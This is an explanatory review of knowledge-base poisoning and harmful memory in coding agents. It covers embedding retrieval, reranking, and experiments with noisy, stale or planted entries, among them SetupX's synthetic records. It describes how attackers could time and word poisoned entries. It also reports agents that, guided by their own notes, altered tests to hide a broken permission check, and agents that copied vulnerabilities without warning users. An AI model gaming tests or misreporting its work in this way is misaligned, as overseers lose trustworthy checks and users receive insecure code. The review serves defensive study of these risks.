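# Knowledge-base poisoning in coding agents: bad entries that resemble genuine ones

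## How coding agents retrieve stored knowledge

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work with little human help. Given a bug report, for example, it searches the project's files, edits the code, runs the tests, reads the output and tries again. Some coding agents also search a knowledge base while they work. Its entries might be example code, passages of documentation or notes on what fixed an earlier problem. Knowledge-base poisoning means adding harmful entries so that an agent finds them and acts on them. Entries can also cause harm without an attacker, because someone made a mistake or because an agent applies a sound fix to the wrong problem. Bad entries are troublesome when they closely resemble good ones, because a search that finds the good ones tends to find them too.

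Developers give coding agents a knowledge base because the model alone does not know enough. In *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 133 studies of automated work on issues, which are a software project's bug reports and feature requests. They point out that a model's knowledge from training can have gaps, be out of date or fit some other project better than the one at hand. Most of the systems surveyed get the missing knowledge from the project's existing code and from development tools. A growing number also use the project's history and the agent's own past attempts.

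*SWE-Exp* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) was an early measurement of how much records of past attempts help a coding agent, using language models from 2025. The researchers first ran an existing agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. A language model then distilled the attempts, including failed ones, into short experience records, and a new agent attempted the same issues with access to those records. For each issue, the researchers withheld records from later issues in the same project. With DeepSeek-V3 as its model, the new agent resolved 42.0% of the issues when given one record and 37.8% when given none, a difference of 21 issues. With the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, it resolved 73.0%, compared with 70.8% for SWE-Search, the agent that SWE-Exp extends.

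A bug in the web framework Django illustrates how a record helps. Every checkbox in a group appeared ticked, whatever its real value. Without a record, the agent patched the code for the group. When it had a record about methods that alter their inputs, it traced the fault to the code for the single checkbox, which was changing a shared dictionary.

The test conditions favored the records. The model that wrote them knew which attempts had passed, and some records cite the correct fix, which an agent on a live project would not have. The resolution rate fell to 39.8% with two records and 39.0% with four. When the researchers pasted in past issues and their patches instead of distilled records, the agent resolved 36.0%, slightly fewer than with no records, even though every patch was genuine and correct. That difference is nine issues and may be due to chance.

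### Three kinds of store

The first kind holds code examples (functions, snippets and patches) that the agent can imitate. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) note in *CodePoisonRAG* that developers often assemble such stores from public repositories, public datasets and curated collections, and assume that these sources are benign. Anyone who publishes a dataset or gets a contribution accepted into an open-source project can therefore add entries to the store without accessing the systems of the company that runs the agent. Sometimes the store is the project's own code, split into chunks and indexed, so colleagues and outside contributors who can get a change into the project can also add entries to the store.

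A second kind of stored knowledge is library documentation, which explains how to call a piece of software, what each version does, or how a team wants things done. Library maintainers write much of it with help from open-source contributors, and colleagues write the internal part. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) describes companies that connect the agent to internal documentation and ticketing systems through MCP servers, which are add-on programs that give an agent access to outside tools and data. Once a ticketing system is connected, anyone who can file a ticket can write text that the agent may retrieve.

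Experience records are different because the agent writes them itself. A record in SWE-Exp consists of a "perspective" (how the earlier attempt understood the problem) and a "modification" (the general strategy for the fix). Commercial products have simpler versions. Claude Code saves what it learns to a memory file and loads the first 200 lines or 25KB at the start of each session, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a source-code study of 13 open-source agents, found that Cline and Gemini CLI let the model write lasting instructions into files in the project repository, while Codex CLI extracts memories from past sessions in the background.

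The instruction files in Cline and Gemini CLI load into later sessions without a similarity search, so a bad line in one can reach the model without resembling anything. Colleagues who can change the repository can also change those files. Strangers can influence experience records indirectly, because the agent distils these records from runs in which it read other people's code, error messages and instructions.

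### One query, step by step

A coding agent installing a Python project might get the error "ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'yaml'". One of its stored experience records may cover a similar failure.

Before the agent searches, an embedding model, usually separate from the model that writes the code, converts each entry into an embedding, a list of often a thousand or more numbers. Similar texts get similar lists. If the store is a codebase, the indexing software first splits the files into chunks such as functions or classes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a small example with CodeBERT, which embeds both code and ordinary language, so a question in English can have an embedding similar to that of a function that answers it.

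Now the same embedding model converts the error message, perhaps with a summary of what the agent was doing. This gives a query vector q. The search software compares q with the vector e of each entry by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two:

cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖) = Σ qᵢeᵢ / (√Σqᵢ² × √Σeᵢ²)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths, so only their directions count. Two vectors score 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, using vectors of two numbers instead of a thousand, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. The entries closest to the query form its embedding neighbourhood.

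A high score indicates resemblance, but the advice may still be wrong or not apply. *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a paper about an agent that installs software projects, describes the same error as in this example. One ModuleNotFoundError comes from a missing system library and another from a missing Python package, and the two need different fixes.

The search then sorts the entries by score and returns the best k, a step called top-k retrieval. SWE-Exp and SetupX both set k to 10. Because this selects entries by rank, the search returns ten records even when the store holds nothing useful about the problem, unless the designers add a minimum score.

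Many systems pass these candidates to a reranker, a second model that reads them and reorders or drops some. The embedding model processes the query and each entry separately, and the system compares only the resulting numbers. A reranker reads the query and entry together, so it can notice details that the numbers may not capture clearly, such as a different operating system or a condition in the second sentence. Because it is slower, it reads only the ten candidates instead of the whole store. SetupX keeps three of the ten and SWE-Exp keeps one.

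In SWE-Exp, most of the benefit of retrieval on this benchmark, with this model, came from having another model read and rerank the candidate records. When Chen and colleagues selected records by similarity alone, the issue resolution rate fell from 42.0% to 38.2%, only two issues better than the 37.8% with no records. However, the reranker was ranking genuine records by relevance, and none had been planted to deceive it.

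The remaining entries go into the prompt, the text that the language model receives. Gadey and colleagues write this last step as y = LLM(q, E), where q is the query, E the set of retrieved entries and y the output. Changing E can therefore change y, even with the same model and the same request. In this example, the entry might recommend installing the package PyYAML, which supplies the missing module. The agent runs the command, and if the terminal prints another error, the cycle can start again. A single task may involve many such lookups, and each could bring a bad entry into the prompt.

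How much an agent relies on a retrieved entry depends on its design. In an early version of SWE-Exp, the planning component could cite records explicitly in its instructions. It kept relying on them even after exploring the code had given it better information, and it sometimes applied the wrong strategy. SWE-Exp performed better when it supplied the record as background that the planner could ignore.

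### Which products search by embeddings

The main alternative to embeddings is agentic search. The model searches for exact strings or patterns with commands such as grep, then opens files and follows what it finds. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) compares the two methods. Text search needs no index and is exact when the task is to follow a named class to its parent, but it returns large amounts of raw text, which accumulate in the model's limited context. Embedding search can find code whose wording the model could not guess, but it also returns passages that are merely similar.

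Widely used products differ in which methods they use, and the balance shifted during 2026. GitHub Copilot uses both. In March, GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) announced an embedding-based search tool, which cut task time by 2% in GitHub's own tests and left quality unchanged. By early May, GitHub (2026) had extended semantic indexing to all workspaces in the editor Visual Studio Code, although a company's policy can still disable it for some of them. Visual Studio Code's *How Copilot understands your workspace* describes an agent that chooses between semantic search, grep and other tools. The agent can also run a semantic search over other GitHub repositories, for instance to look up how a library works, and those repositories may be written by people the developer doesn't know.

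Copilot is still widely used, but its adoption fell to 21% in May–July 2026 from 29% a year earlier, according to JetBrains (2026), which makes programming tools. GitLab's agentic chat can also use embedding search, according to partiaga (2026) in *Semantic Code Search*, as can the desktop coding agent described in Snowflake's *Semantic code search*.

Cursor, at 12% in the JetBrains figures, moved in the opposite direction, away from embedding search. In the spring of 2026 it still advertised that adding embedding search to grep made answers about a codebase 12.5% more accurate than grep alone. By late July its staff were telling users, in the forum thread *Delete index button disappeared*, that the company was phasing the index out. In another thread, *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, staff explained that models had become so good at text search that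 the separate semantic path no longer helped meaningfully, and that Cursor no longer computes embeddings of users' code. One participant objected that grep needs a word to start from, and that a question about a concept may not supply one, especially in code with inconsistent names. The staff replied that the agent now tries several likely words in parallel.

Claude Code also works without an embedding index. Anthropic argues that an index lags behind a busy team's changes and may return a function that someone renamed two weeks ago, without indicating that the result is out of date. The company concedes that its approach works best when the agent has enough context to know where to look. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, uses a fast version of grep and has no built-in embedding index, according to Daniel Vaughan's blog (2026). Of the 13 open-source agents in *Inside the Scaffold*,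 eight let the model navigate by keyword search, including OpenCode, which has 7% adoption according to JetBrains. Only one, Moatless Tools, offers embedding search as a tool the model can call.

Embedding search is far from universal for finding code in the current project, so results from a laboratory agent that depends on it do not carry over directly to Claude Code or Cursor. They apply more closely to Copilot, to agents with a searchable bank of experience records, such as SWE-Exp and SetupX, and to any agent whose owners attach an outside store through an add-on. Anthropic mentions teams that built search tools for Claude Code this way, and such tools could use embeddings. Text search can also return bad entries that resemble good ones, since grep will find a faulty function that shares its name and vocabulary with a sound one.

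## Noise, poison and ordinary mistakes

An entry is bad for a task if the agent does worse with it than without it. Researchers test this by running the same task with and without the entry in the prompt and comparing the scores. If y¹ is the score with the entry and y⁰ the score without it, the entry's effect is y¹ − y⁰. The entry is bad if this effect is negative on average, over enough runs to even out luck.

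In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 98 public "skills", which are documents of instructions and code templates that users install for a coding agent. They generated ten tasks per skill and ran each task with and without the skill, under four combinations of agent and model. Two skills did statistically significant harm, four helped, and 92 had no detectable effect. Chance could explain most of those six results, since a 5% significance threshold could flag about five of 98 skills even if none had any effect. The largest effects are more convincing because they had the same direction in all four combinations. A skill about asyncio, a Python library, lowered the share of checks passed by 17 percentage points.

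One failure came from a template that was correct and closely matched the task. The task was to add four workflow files, which automate jobs on GitHub, to a folder named ci/. Without the skill that contained the template, Claude Code with the model Haiku 4.5 passed all 16 checks. With the skill, it put the files in the folder used by the template, where GitHub normally looks for them, instead of ci/, and failed 14 of the 16 checks. The template was for almost the same kind of file.

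Whether an entry is bad also depends on the agent. When the agent changed from Codex to Claude Code and the model stayed the same, 40 of the 98 skills switched between helping and hurting, although some of these switches are probably due to chance. *The Distracting Effect* (2025), a study of question answering, similarly measures a passage's harm for a particular query and model.

### Four separate questions

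An entry that did harm may be false, true but misapplied, or too vague to help, and the harm alone does not show which. Intent is a separate question, and the text may not settle it, because an attacker and a tired colleague can write the same line.

Poison is an entry that an attacker places to make the agent do what the attacker wants. A mistake is made in good faith. Whoever writes an entry, which may be the agent itself, can get something wrong, or an agent can apply a sound entry to the wrong problem. Noise is material that doesn't help with the task but can distract the agent, even if it is true. Researchers can also make synthetic noise by altering genuine entries, to test how it affects an agent.

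Vague entries often just waste money. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) tested files that describe a repository to coding agents. The files did not generally raise success rates, but they increased the cost of running the model by over 20% on average. Agents followed specific instructions well, but general overviews did not help. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no gain in correctness from style guides and architectural notes, though with only three Python repositories it could have missed a gain of around ten points.

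### Hard cases

**Correct advice for another Python version.** Python has included tomllib, a module for reading configuration files, since version 3.11. Advice to import it is right for a project on Python 3.12 but wrong for one on 3.10, where the import fails. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) provides notation that separates two causes of this error. Let H be the experience behind a note m. Then sc(H) is the set of situations in which its lesson holds, sc(m) is the set that the note's wording covers, and sc_π(m) is the set in which the agent π acts on the note.

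If the note recommends tomllib without specifying a Python version, sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H), so the note is too broad and is false for some projects. If it specifies Python 3.11 or later and the agent still follows it on 3.10, the note is true and the agent has misapplied it. Adding the missing condition would fix the broad note, but it would not help with an agent that ignores conditions.

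Some bad entries contain working code with a security hole. For example, a function might look up a user by pasting the name straight into a database query. It works for ordinary names, so its description is true and its tests pass, but an attacker can type a database command instead of a name. Such an entry is bad only if the scoring includes security, and only for tasks where the same hole could arise.

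**A true lesson from a lucky run.** Agents' results vary between runs, so the step that a record credits may not have caused the success. For their benchmark of coding agents with memory, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026, *MemDev-Bench*) selected 133 tasks that an agent without memory had failed at least twice in three attempts. In new attempts, still without memory, the agent solved 35.3% of them. Suppose it had reinstalled a package before one of these successes. A record that the agent reinstalled the package and the tests passed would be true, but "reinstalling the package fixes this" could be false. As Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, stored runs show what happened but don't establish that the agent's explanation was right. The lesson may still be sound, in which case the entry is good, even though the lucky run is poor evidence for it.

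Correct advice can become false without anyone editing it. The database company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building interfaces. For 13 days afterwards, according to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), its repository still contained a file for agents that listed the dashboard's version as React 18 and included an instruction to skip React 19 patterns. Adding the new fact to a store does not necessarily solve the problem. *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (2026) notes that a memory searched by similarity keeps both versions, and that the model cannot tell which is current.

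Outdated advice may create extra work without preventing success. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents worked from instructions with an outdated test command. In 64 of 80 runs, the command at least once ran no tests and showed no error. Agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, but they did more work, so counting only fixed bugs would make the advice look harmless. Other outdated advice makes the code itself wrong. When an old rule specified floating-point numbers for amounts of money, which can introduce rounding errors, agents complied even though the existing code used whole cents. *Codified Context* (2026), a report from practice, describes at least two occasions when outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes.

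### CTIM-Rover: a memory that did not help

In *From Knowledge to Noise*, Lindenbauer, Groh and Schütze (2025) tested whether lessons from earlier tasks would improve a software agent, with no attacker involved. They added memory to AutoCodeRover, an existing agent that locates a bug and then writes a patch, and called the result CTIM-Rover (for "cross-task-instance memory").

To build the memory, the researchers ran the agent on 401 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to three attempts at each, and collected 183 successful runs. They added 53 successful AutoCodeRover runs from a related benchmark. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 compared successful runs with one another and with failed attempts at the same task, and used the comparisons to write short lessons, first about software work in general and then about each project. It could also edit lessons and vote them up or down, and lessons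 with enough downvotes were deleted. The researchers capped the number of lessons at the square root of the number of successful runs, rounded up, which would allow 16 lessons for all 236 runs.

During testing, the agent, running on GPT-4o, received all the lessons at the start of a task, whether or not they were relevant. The full version also received the most similar past run, provided that its cosine similarity reached 90%. About 62% of tasks had such a run. The test covered 45 tasks:

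| What the agent received | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No memory (AutoCodeRover) | 19 (42%) |
| Lessons and a similar past run | 18 (40%) |
| A similar past run only | 18 (40%) |
| General lessons only | 16 (36%) |
| General and project lessons | 14 (31%) |
| Project lessons only | 14 (31%) |

At worst, the agent with memory completed five fewer tasks than the agent without it, a gap that could be due to chance in a test this small. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the memory did not help than that it did harm.

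Lindenbauer and colleagues attribute the results to noise. They suspect that irrelevant lessons distracted the agent and that the size limit reduced the lessons to generalities. One lesson begins "Always confirm that referenced methods or variables exist, are spelled correctly", which applies to almost any program. Three of the four lessons listed for the Requests project concern Django and were apparently misfiled, but they could not have affected the scores because no test task came from Requests.

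They also examined two failures. In one, the agent had to repair the Django function to_python but investigated another function, clean. The word "clean" appeared in a lesson about web addresses. When the researchers removed that lesson and tried again, the agent solved the task. In the other, the agent did not search for FIXTURE_DIRS, a name from the bug report. The researchers suspected that the lessons, which contained no names in capitals, had steered it toward lowercase ones. When the researchers added the line "GRANDMA LIKES PASTA" to the memory, the agent solved the task. These repairs suggest that even irrelevant words can redirect an agent, but the evidence is weak because an agent may succeed on a second attempt anyway.

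As a remedy, the researchers proposed using embeddings to retrieve only the relevant lessons. Their own results offer little support for this, because they had already used embeddings to choose the similar past run, and it did not improve the score. Retrieving lessons might work better, though, since a lesson is much shorter than a whole past run.

Newer agents benefit more from memory. On the 133 hard tasks in MemDev-Bench, the best of five memory systems raised the success rate from 35.3% to 42.6%. But memory also caused failures on easier tasks. Among tasks the agent had solved in all three fresh attempts without memory, Chen and colleagues found 115 failed runs in which a remembered solution had visibly shaped the failing decision. Most often, the agent had applied an old solution to the wrong component or stage, sometimes after finding the right file. In other runs it relied on assumptions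 that no longer held, changed more than the task required, or stuck with a remembered fix despite contrary evidence. A filter for malicious text would have no basis for removing such memories.

### Agents that write their own bad entries

An agent can complete a task correctly and still write a harmful note about it. Liang and colleagues gave agents ten maintenance sessions in which the code was correct and a test was out of date. The agents rightly updated the tests and kept notes on what they had done. The researchers then used 50 new cases in which the test was correct and a safeguard in the code was broken, so the agent should have left the failing test alone and reported the problem.

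Without notes, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test in 3.2% of runs so that it no longer caught the defect. With its own notes, it did so in 82.3%. In one case, a broken permission check gave unknown users an administrator's rights, and most of the altered tests required that such users be able to delete data. When Sonnet 5 received the full transcripts of the ten sessions instead of its notes, the rate was 0.8%, so for this model the harm came from how it had summarized the sessions. The older Sonnet 4.6 also made this mistake with transcripts, in 44.7% of runs compared with 11.0% without memory. The experiment loaded the memory automatically, so it does not show how often a search would have retrieved that memory.

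Deleting a bad note may not remove its influence, because the agent may relearn the mistaken rule from records of runs in which it followed that rule. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction and found patterns consistent with it, though in household, shopping and science simulations rather than in coding. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports a related effect in a driving agent, whose performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs after the researchers put errors in its initial memory.

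### Vulnerabilities copied from existing code

An honest mistake in example code can spread as a security flaw. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, measured this by giving agents the same task in repositories that differed only in how secure the existing code was.

Their first experiment had 96 backend tasks: 24 web applications, each in four programming frameworks. The agent built its application beside up to five finished ones that it did not need for the task. The researchers prepared secure and insecure versions of these neighboring applications, and ran the tasks without neighbors for comparison. Compared with having no neighbors, insecure neighbors lowered the share of applications that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, while secure neighbors raised it by 4.4 points.

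The second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. The researchers removed code from the site of a known memory-safety bug and asked the agent to write it again. The two tasks in a pair differed in whether similar code elsewhere in the project followed a secure pattern. In OpenSC, a smart-card project, GPT-5.6 Sol included a bounds check only when a neighboring file had one. Across five models, the share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

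The 3.4 and 35.4 figures are not directly comparable, because the C and C++ experiment had no version without related code. The comparable backend figure is 7.8 points, the gap between secure and insecure neighbors. Most of the remaining difference probably arises because agents had to read the surrounding code to complete the C and C++ tasks but could ignore the neighboring applications in the backend tasks. The researchers also selected C and C++ tasks that had similar code nearby, so 35.4 points is not an estimate for coding tasks in general.

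The agents could often recognize the flaws they had copied. When asked to review their own vulnerable C and C++ code, three of the agents identified the specific bug in 69.9% of cases on average. In a separate copy of the conversation, the researchers asked why the agent had written the code that way, and in 76.5% of cases it cited other code with a similar flaw. These explanations may be rationalizations, but the paired repositories show independently that the existing code caused the difference in results. The agents seldom warned the user about the flaw unprompted, doing so in 0% to 11.8% of final responses, depending on the model.

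Warning agents not to copy bugs narrowed the gap in the C and C++ tasks but did not close it. In the backend tasks, agents given this warning gained less from secure neighboring examples than agents told to follow the existing style. The warned agents seemed to rely less on every example, rather than pick out the sound ones.

The agents in this study found existing code by browsing files in the repository, so the study does not show how often an embedding search would return a flawed example. It does suggest that once such an example is in the prompt, an agent may use it as a template even when it can spot the flaw. Two other findings probably apply to knowledge bases too. Five insecure neighbors did more damage than one, at least when the researchers told agents to follow the existing style. The effects were small and inconsistent when the neighbors' flaws were of kinds that the new application's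 tests did not cover. The effect may be smaller with a knowledge base, because agents have good reason to match the conventions of the project they are working on and less reason to imitate a snippet from elsewhere.

### What intent changes

Sun and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, but they expect poisoned examples to work through the same mechanism. Unlike a careless developer, an attacker can choose a common task to target, such as checking passwords, and plant vulnerable examples designed for it. An accidental flaw ends up wherever the developer was working and spreads only to tasks where it fits.

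An attacker can also guess likely queries and word the entry to match them, while a mistaken entry ranks high in a search only if it happens to resemble the query. A high rank may make an entry more persuasive, since *The Distracting Effect* found that higher-ranked irrelevant passages were more likely to mislead a model.

An attacker can publish an entry just after a library changes, when few genuine entries cover the new version, or keep an entry accurate until people trust it and then edit it. If a filter blocks the entry, the attacker can rewrite it and try again. A filter's success against honest mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how well it will stop poison.

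## Synthetic noise in a repository-setup agent

The harmful entries described so far came from people and agents acting in good faith, but Zhou and colleagues made bad entries on purpose. In an experiment published in May 2026, they added 1,770 synthetic records to the 600 genuine ones that their agent, SetupX, searches while it installs software projects. SetupX then failed to set up four or five more projects in 100, a difference that could be due to chance.

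The synthetic records were built from genuine ones so that a search would have trouble telling the two apart. *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, uses a milder kind of noise. It preloads 20 randomly chosen skills unrelated to the tasks, which should be easier to keep out of search results.

### Getting a repository to run

SetupX starts with a repository and a fresh container (an isolated Linux system) and has an hour to make the project work. The project may need a particular version of Python, dozens of packages, a compiler or a system library. Its tests and documented commands have to run, so an installation that finishes without errors is not enough.

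Zhou and colleagues define success formally. For a repository R, let F_R be the set of things that should run, such as the test suite and the commands in the documentation. An environment E is valid under this condition:

Valid(E, R) ⇔ E ∈ D, and Run(f, E) ∉ C_fail for every f in F_R

Here D is the set of environments that other people can reproduce as container images, and C_fail is the set of failures that the setup caused, such as incompatible versions, missing build tools and incomplete installations. A bug in the project's own code does not count against the agent.

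The benchmark consists of 100 Python repositories from EnvBench, a collection of 329. The researchers kept repositories with detectable tests, used a trial run to sort them by difficulty, and chose 44 easy, 37 medium and 19 hard ones. The easy ones include lark, which has few dependencies. Acme, one of the hard ones, involves TensorFlow and JAX, two machine-learning frameworks whose versions have to match closely.

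Setup tools often report success too early. For one tool in the comparison, 90% of repositories passed an automatic check for missing imports, but only 38% passed when an agent tried the imports inside the container. SetupX therefore leaves the final verdict to two more agents, a prosecutor and a judge.

The prosecutor looks for reasons to fail the setup and is told to prosecute when in doubt. It imports the main packages, launches a sample of the documented commands, runs the tests itself and files charges with evidence. The judge runs one or two commands of its own for each charge. It dismisses a charge if the evidence does not hold up, if the problem concerns an optional package or if the cause lies outside the setup. A repository fails if the judge upholds a single charge or if time runs out.

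The setup agent, the prosecutor and the judge normally all use the same language model, qwen3.5-plus. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often the judge's verdicts agree with human ones on the 100 repositories. Rerunning the prosecutor and judge on the same case might also produce a different verdict, which would add some randomness to every score below.

### What an experience record contains

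The researchers call an experience record an XPU, short for "eXPerience Unit". Each XPU has an identifier and four other fields. Their example is about Poetry, a tool that manages a Python project's packages and records their exact versions in a lock file.

| Field | Contents of the Poetry record |
|---|---|
| Signals | Keywords such as "poetry.lock" and "dependency conflict"; error patterns such as "version solving failed"; a description of the situation |
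| Advice | Do not work around Poetry by installing packages with pip; keep the locked versions and resolve the conflict inside Poetry |
| Atoms (executable steps) | Inspect the project file and the lock file, then run Poetry's install command |
| Telemetry | 63 hits, 37 successes, 15 failures |

The README in Zhou and colleagues' code release lists one more part of the signals, called applicability. It gives the programming language, operating system, Python version and tools the record is meant for. The printed Poetry example has no such conditions.

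This advice addresses a failure seen in a rival tool, Repo2Run. When Repo2Run tried to install the smart-home project FHEMPY, Poetry stopped because of a conflict in the locked versions. Repo2Run repeated similar commands, then fell back on pip, Python's standard installer, which installed different versions and caused a chain of further errors.

After a run, SetupX has a language model read the log, the prosecutor's charges and the judge's verdict. The model traces each problem forward to the action that fixed it and turns the pair into a record. It is instructed to treat the charges as the best source of lessons and to use them first. The records may therefore teach the agent to satisfy this particular prosecutor as well as to make projects work. That would inflate the measured benefit of the store, but would matter less in a comparison between a clean store and a noisy one.

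The researchers collected records from the whole EnvBench pool and removed those from the 100 test repositories, which left the 600 genuine records.

### Four ways to spoil a record

The largest class of noise, context perturbation, has 600 entries. A script copied each genuine record and changed only its conditions. It picked a Python version between 3.8 and 3.13 at random, broadened the list of operating systems and added a packaging tool such as conda or uv. A copy of the Poetry record might specify Python 3.9 and conda but give the same advice about Poetry.

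For a Poetry conflict, that advice is still right, so the copy is close to a duplicate. The advice becomes wrong only when the fix depends on the conditions, as with the tomllib module, which exists from Python 3.11 onward. More often, the copy would do harm by taking the place of a different, useful record in the prompt. To prevent this, SetupX normally looks for existing records with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 before storing a new one, and asks a language model whether to merge them. The copies must have bypassed that step, since the noisy store kept all 2,370 entries.

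Cross-grafting produced 450 entries, most of which would be wrong for the error they match. The script drew three genuine records at random, A, B and C. It combined A's conditions with B's signals and C's advice, and took some executable steps from one of the three. If the Poetry record is B, the new entry matches a "version solving failed" error but might advise installing a missing compiler. If the Poetry record is C, an agent facing a compiler error might read advice not to work around Poetry, in a project that doesn't use Poetry.

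A grafted entry can also contradict itself, with advice about one problem and commands for another. This should rarely matter in SetupX, because the agent reads the advice and writes its own commands to suit the project. It uses the stored steps only if it has written none of its own.

Another 450 entries came from what the researchers call generalization blur. The script replaced each record's specific advice with one of 12 generic templates, such as "install project dependencies" or "check the Python version". It also replaced the keywords with one of six generic groups and deleted the executable steps. In the Poetry record, this removes the warning against pip. The remaining advice is not false, but an agent that reads "install project dependencies" during a Poetry conflict could easily use pip, the mistake the original record was written to prevent.

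These three classes account for 1,500 of the 1,770 entries. The other 270 are in the fourth class, labeled "cross-language drift" in the README, which does not explain how the script builds them. The name suggests that they contain advice meant for another programming language. For example, a Python project with a lock conflict might get instructions for clearing a JavaScript package folder. If so, most of these entries would be wrong for a benchmark of Python projects.

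The noisy store therefore held about three synthetic entries for every genuine one, but this ratio overstates how bad the store was. The 600 genuine records and their 600 copies, 51% of the store, all paired an error with its original advice. The vague entries made up another 19%. Only the grafts and the language class, at most 720 entries or 30% of the store, attached an error to advice from elsewhere.

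Zhou and colleagues state that all the synthetic entries lie near genuine ones in embedding space, but they report no similarity scores. This is plausible for the context copies, which barely differ from their originals, but less obvious for the vague entries. Twelve templates and six keyword groups allow only 72 combinations, so on average about six vague entries share the same advice and keywords. Some of them may be closer to one another than to the records they came from.

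### Results on 100 repositories

The researchers compared two ways of choosing which records reach the agent. In the reranked settings, SetupX's reranker chose up to three of the ten candidates. It was instructed to prefer advice that addresses the current problem and to drop anything irrelevant. In the unreranked settings, the agent received the top three search results.

| Knowledge base | Selection | Model | Repositories passed |
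|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | qwen3.5-plus | 82 |
| Clean | Reranked | qwen3.5-plus | 92 |
| Clean | Unreranked | qwen3.5-plus | 86 |
| Noisy | Reranked | qwen3.5-plus | 88 |
| Noisy | Unreranked | qwen3.5-plus | 81 |
| Clean | Reranked | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92 |

Noise lowered the score by four repositories with reranking and by five without it. Without reranking, the agent scored one repository lower with the noisy store than with no store.

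Reranking gained seven repositories on the noisy store and six on the clean one, which is weak evidence for Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that reranking is a critical buffer when the store is noisy. The one-repository difference between the gains has a standard error of almost seven, so a real protective effect could also have gone unnoticed. A reranker may be useful mainly because it picks the most relevant of several genuine records, as it did in SWE-Exp, where nobody had added any noise.

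### Whether the loss is real

The researchers ran each setting once and leave repeated evaluation to future work. If the runs are independent, the standard error is 4.2 points for the difference between 92 and 88 and 5.2 points for the difference between 86 and 81. Each loss is therefore about one standard error, and a gap that large would appear about a third of the time even if the noise had no effect. Both differences are losses, which is some evidence of an effect, but their average of 4.5 points still has a standard error of 3.4.

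A paired test could be more sensitive, since every setting used the same repositories. The exact McNemar test excludes repositories with the same outcome in both runs and checks whether the rest split evenly. Even the most favorable split would not make the result for noise statistically significant. If four repositories had switched from passing to failing and none had switched back, the p-value would be 0.125. With five and none, it would be 0.0625. Both are above the usual threshold of 0.05, and any repository that switched the other way would raise them further.

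Repeated runs of other coding agents show how easily such gaps arise. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent configuration ten times on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One of the steadier agents solved 63.5% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. On 100 tasks of the same kind, that standard deviation would grow to about 2.5 points, and the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. SetupX may vary somewhat less, because it passes most of its repositories and fewer are borderline.

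*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) also reports a power analysis, which found that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs on the 500 tasks. An effect twice as large needs a quarter as many attempts, so the researchers would have needed roughly 11 runs of each setting on 100 repositories to detect a 4-point loss reliably.

The evidence that a clean, reranked store helps is stronger. The gain from 82 to 92 is just over two standard errors. Zhou and colleagues list the outcome for every repository in these two runs, and a paired test on those outcomes gives a p-value of about 0.02. At least two projects, the machine-learning libraries trax and neuralforecast, passed without the store and failed with it, although all the records were genuine. Each condition was run only once, so it is unclear whether the records misled the agent or the failures were due to chance.

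By contrast, the unreranked clean store beat having no store by only four repositories, again less than one standard error. It is therefore uncertain whether unreranked retrieval had any benefit for noise to "wipe out".

Other research on agent memory has had the same difficulty, even with more data. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) tested their own memory system on 99 bug-fixing tasks, with three runs per task in each main condition. Of 297 paired runs, 20 succeeded only with the memory and 12 only without it. The gain of 2.7 percentage points has a p-value of 0.22, so the researchers do not call it significant.

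### Why the noise may have done little

If the true loss is about four or five repositories, several things could explain why three bad records for every good one did no more damage.

One reason is that the benchmark leaves little room for a store to improve results. SetupX passes 82 of the 100 repositories without stored advice, so good records can add at most 18 passes. Noise could prevent those gains or break projects that would otherwise have passed. SetupX still passed 81 with the noisy, unreranked store, which suggests that the noise did not break many projects on balance. SetupX also tries a retrieved fix on a snapshot of the container and can undo it, which limits the harm from bad advice.

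The agent may also have recognized that some of the advice was unsuitable. In one *REM* condition, the agent began each task with a summary of an unrelated earlier run. It used only 3.4% of the file and function names in that summary, compared with 45.7% when the summary came from a related run. Across five conditions that supplied summaries or full transcripts, including this one, the agent solved 22 to 24 of the 99 tasks, compared with 23 without memory. Chen and colleagues ran those conditions only once, and even the related summaries brought no gain, so the test is weak evidence about the harm from advice that looks relevant. An agent may find it easy to ignore compiler advice during a Poetry conflict but harder to ignore advice for the wrong version of Poetry.

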